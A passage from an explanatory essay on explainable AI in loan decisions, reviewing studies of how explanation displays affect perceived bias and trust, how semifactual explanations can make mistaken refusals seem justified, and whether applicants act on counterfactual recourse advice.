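| Profiles (graphs of how the output changes with each feature) | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood the model better tended to perceive more bias and therefore trust it less, which was appropriate because the model was biased. People perceived the least bias when they saw the profiles, so a developer who aimed only to increase trust would have chosen that display. Yet the profiles showed exactly what would happen if only the applicant's sex changed, which is how an auditor would test for bias. People had to work out the importance of this evidence from a graph.

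Further experiments brought the total to 818 participants and changed one thing at a time. Stating the effects of features explicitly helped people notice bias, and making the model fairer increased trust. But a different display could also increase trust by making the same model seem less biased, so a lender could gain trust without treating anyone more fairly.

Professionals can miss bias too. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Biased AI with explanations reduced their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. That figure combines the effects of the advice and the explanations, so it does not show that the explanations reduced accuracy further. The dermatologists who audited skin-cancer classifiers had an easier task, since they compared altered images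 specifically to find what the classifiers used.

### When semifactuals persuade too well

Semifactuals are meant to be convincing. Aryal and Keane report that in user tests by Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham, people found semifactual cases more satisfying and had more confidence in them than in the most similar cases. Aryal and Keane also conclude from psychological research that semifactuals persuade people to accept an outcome and discourage them from questioning it.

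A semifactual explanation is useful when the decision is right. In one example, a trainee doctor learns that a tumour would need surgery even if it were half the size. If that is true, the trainee should be more confident about operating.

An explanation's persuasiveness is a fault when it works just as well for wrong decisions. Suppose Ana had really missed only one payment, which would have got her the loan, but the lender had recorded three by mistake. The lender could tell her, "Even if you had earned 59 thousand, we would have refused you." This is true of the classifier, given the wrong record, but it may discourage her from checking that record. If the lender had mistakenly recorded five missed payments, it could have said "even if you had earned 79 thousand". The larger mistake produces a more convincing explanation because a semifactual's strength depends on the distance to the decision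 boundary, not on whether the decision is right.

Aryal and Keane set conditions to stop semifactuals from misleading people:

- The changed feature should not be a proxy.
- The decision should stay the same if the case changes slightly.
- The change should be causally possible.
- The result should not depend on hidden interactions with other features.

"Even if you had lived elsewhere, we would have refused you" breaks the first condition because it could discourage Ana from complaining about the postcode rule. But a semifactual can meet all four conditions and still make a mistaken refusal seem justified.

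Satisfaction and confidence ratings cannot reveal this problem. An experiment would have to give officers semifactuals for both right and wrong recommendations. If officers followed more of both than they did without semifactuals, the semifactuals would be persuading them without improving their judgment.

### Whether people follow the advice they receive

A refused applicant faces a different decision, whether to act on the lender's advice. Most evidence on this comes from hypothetical tasks. In *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), people imagined being one of 100 invented applicants with given preferences. They preferred a new method's advice in 57% of cases and an older method's in 25%, with no preference in the rest. They considered 60% of the new method's suggestions reasonable, compared with 33% of the older method's. But they didn't have to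 carry out any suggestion, such as changing jobs, so these results don't show whether real applicants would.

*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) says that tests of recourse on real users were still missing, because they require a realistic situation in which a person feels that a machine has treated them unfairly. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) reports a similar lack of testing in the approaches it reviewed. No published study seems to have followed refused applicants to find out how many act on a counterfactual and how many then succeed. A lender could run one by randomly varying its refusal letters and recording who reapplies, what they have changed, and whether they repay.

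People may also follow advice too readily. *Show Me How* (2025) tested counterfactual advice combined with a chatbot. Novices knew little about the mistakes chatbots make and seemed inclined to rely on the chatbot too much, while better-informed users were more cautious. The researchers did not measure over-reliance directly.

Even people who follow good advice may not benefit if they are competing with each other. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) simulated many applicants acting on recourse over time and found that recourse was reliable only under very specific conditions. Suppose Ana and Ben both raise their incomes to 60 thousand, but the lender now has money for only one loan and gives it to the applicant with the higher score. Ana scores 0 and Ben scores 6 − 2 − 2 − 1 = 1, so Ben gets the loan and the lender refuses Ana again, even though she did exactly what it suggested.
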